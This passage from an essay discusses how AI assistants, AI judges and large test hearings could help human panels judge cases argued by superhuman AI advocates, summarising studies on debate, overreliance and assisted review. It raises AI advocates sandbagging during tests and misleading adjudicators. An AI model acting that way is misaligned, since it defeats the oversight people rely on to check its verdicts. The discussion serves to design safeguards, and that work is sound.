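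The research itself carries a risk, because detailed knowledge of how judges go wrong would be as useful to an advocate as to an organiser. An advocate trained on it might make either kind of error more likely. Organisers could limit this risk by publishing the safeguards and keeping the most detailed findings private, but outsiders would then find it harder to check that a hearing was fair.

### AI assistants for adjudicators

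An adjudicator could use her own AI system to find errors and explain difficult points. There is decent evidence that such help works on checkable questions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people reviewing court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Working alone, the reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement. With its help, they generally did better than either had done alone. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some.

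Jain and colleagues tried ten versions of their fact-checking assistant on the sentences the AI was least sure about. When people saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Accuracy was 91.3 percent when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people with this evidence decided the rest, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm. An assistant might therefore hinder experienced adjudicators even if it helped them when they were new.

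*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the system it judges. A strong AI system solved a programming or logic problem, and a second one said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker AI judge then marked the solution right or wrong. For three of the five combinations of models, the judge marked solutions clearly better with the critic than when it heard only from the system that had produced the solution. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. If an assistant could do the same for a panel, it would reduce false admissions without raising false exclusions. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rounds added nothing measurable, so the assistant might need to speak only once.

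The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the other two combinations, neither condition held. In one of these, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. These results come from only five combinations of AI models and two kinds of problem, both with definite answers.

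The two conditions are hard to meet together at a hearing. An assistant that could catch a superhuman advocate's errors would need to be about as capable as the advocate, so the adjudicator would be no better at checking the assistant than at checking the advocate. Adding a third system to check the assistant would create the same problem. An assistant that misled the adjudicator could cause either error, depending on which side it favored.

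The assistant could reduce the problem by pointing her to evidence she can examine herself, such as a passage in the doctrine's laws, and withholding its own verdict. The panel could use assistants from several companies, although strong AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Organisers could also test assistants on questions with known answers. None of these measures would help much in a dispute about whether glory could ever justify suffering, because an assistant could offer only its opinion.

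### AI judges

Replacing the human panel with AI judges would close the gap between advocates and adjudicators more directly. An AI judge could read everything and would not get tired. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cox, 2026), the law professor Courtney Cox discusses the objection that machines struggle to explain their decisions. She argues that human judges often struggle too, especially when they are uncertain about what they ought to do.

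However, debate has not consistently helped weaker AI judges, and discussion among several of them can make things worse. In *SLMJury*, no group of AI judges did better through discussion than its best member did alone. A more basic drawback is that using an AI judge leaves the choice of values to whoever trained it. Depending on that training, either error could become more common, and every hearing that used the same judge would repeat it.

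An AI judge could play a more modest role by reading the record and reaching its own verdict in private. If its verdict differed from the panel's, the organisers would hold a second hearing with new adjudicators. Humans would still make the decision, and the drawback would be a few unnecessary hearings.

### Test hearings

Before a panel decides real cases, the organisers could also test it in full hearings, with the same kind of advocates, on cases whose answers people already agree on. The share of abhorrent cases the panel admitted would estimate its rate of false admissions, and the share of acceptable cases it excluded would estimate its rate of false exclusions. Adjudicators could then use these rates to judge how reliable a verdict is.

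A convincing test would have to be large. A process that wrongly admitted one abhorrent system in ten would still get through thirty such tests without a mistake about 4 percent of the time. To show with similar confidence that the error rate was below one in a hundred, the organisers would need about 300 tests without a mistake. If each test used a new panel of twelve, that would require 3,600 people. This is a lot of work, but it is small compared with the stakes of a permanent decision about a billion star systems.

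The advocates would also have to try as hard in the tests as in the real hearing. Buhl and colleagues worry about AI systems that avoid using their best strategies during training, and an advocate could similarly hold back until the verdict counted. The organisers might mix test cases with real ones without telling the advocates or the panel which were which. But this would mean deceiving the adjudicators, and a capable advocate might still recognise the tests.

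Finding agreed answers is the hardest part. UK AISI assumes in its agenda that there is a right answer that someone could in theory discover. But Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that values differ between people and cultures and change over time. The cases that would best test a panel lack an agreed answer. Nearly everyone agrees on some cases, such as chattel slavery, but panel members would recognise these at once and could give the expected answer without following the arguments. A perfect score would therefore show little about how they would handle an unfamiliar doctrine.

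The organisers could get around this by making the answer depend on a hidden fact. For example, they could invent two versions of a harsh religious order that look the same from outside. In the first, any member may leave, while in the second, the leaders imprison those who try. People who disagree about much else might still agree that only the first deserves a share. Different panels would hear each version, and the organisers could count how often an advocate got the second admitted or the first excluded. They could also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order's name, and see whether the verdicts changed.

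Such tests would measure how well a panel resists being misled about facts. They could not show whether its moral standards were right, because the organisers would have used the same standards to write the answers. In a society that kept slaves, the organisers might have agreed that excluding the slaveholders was an error.
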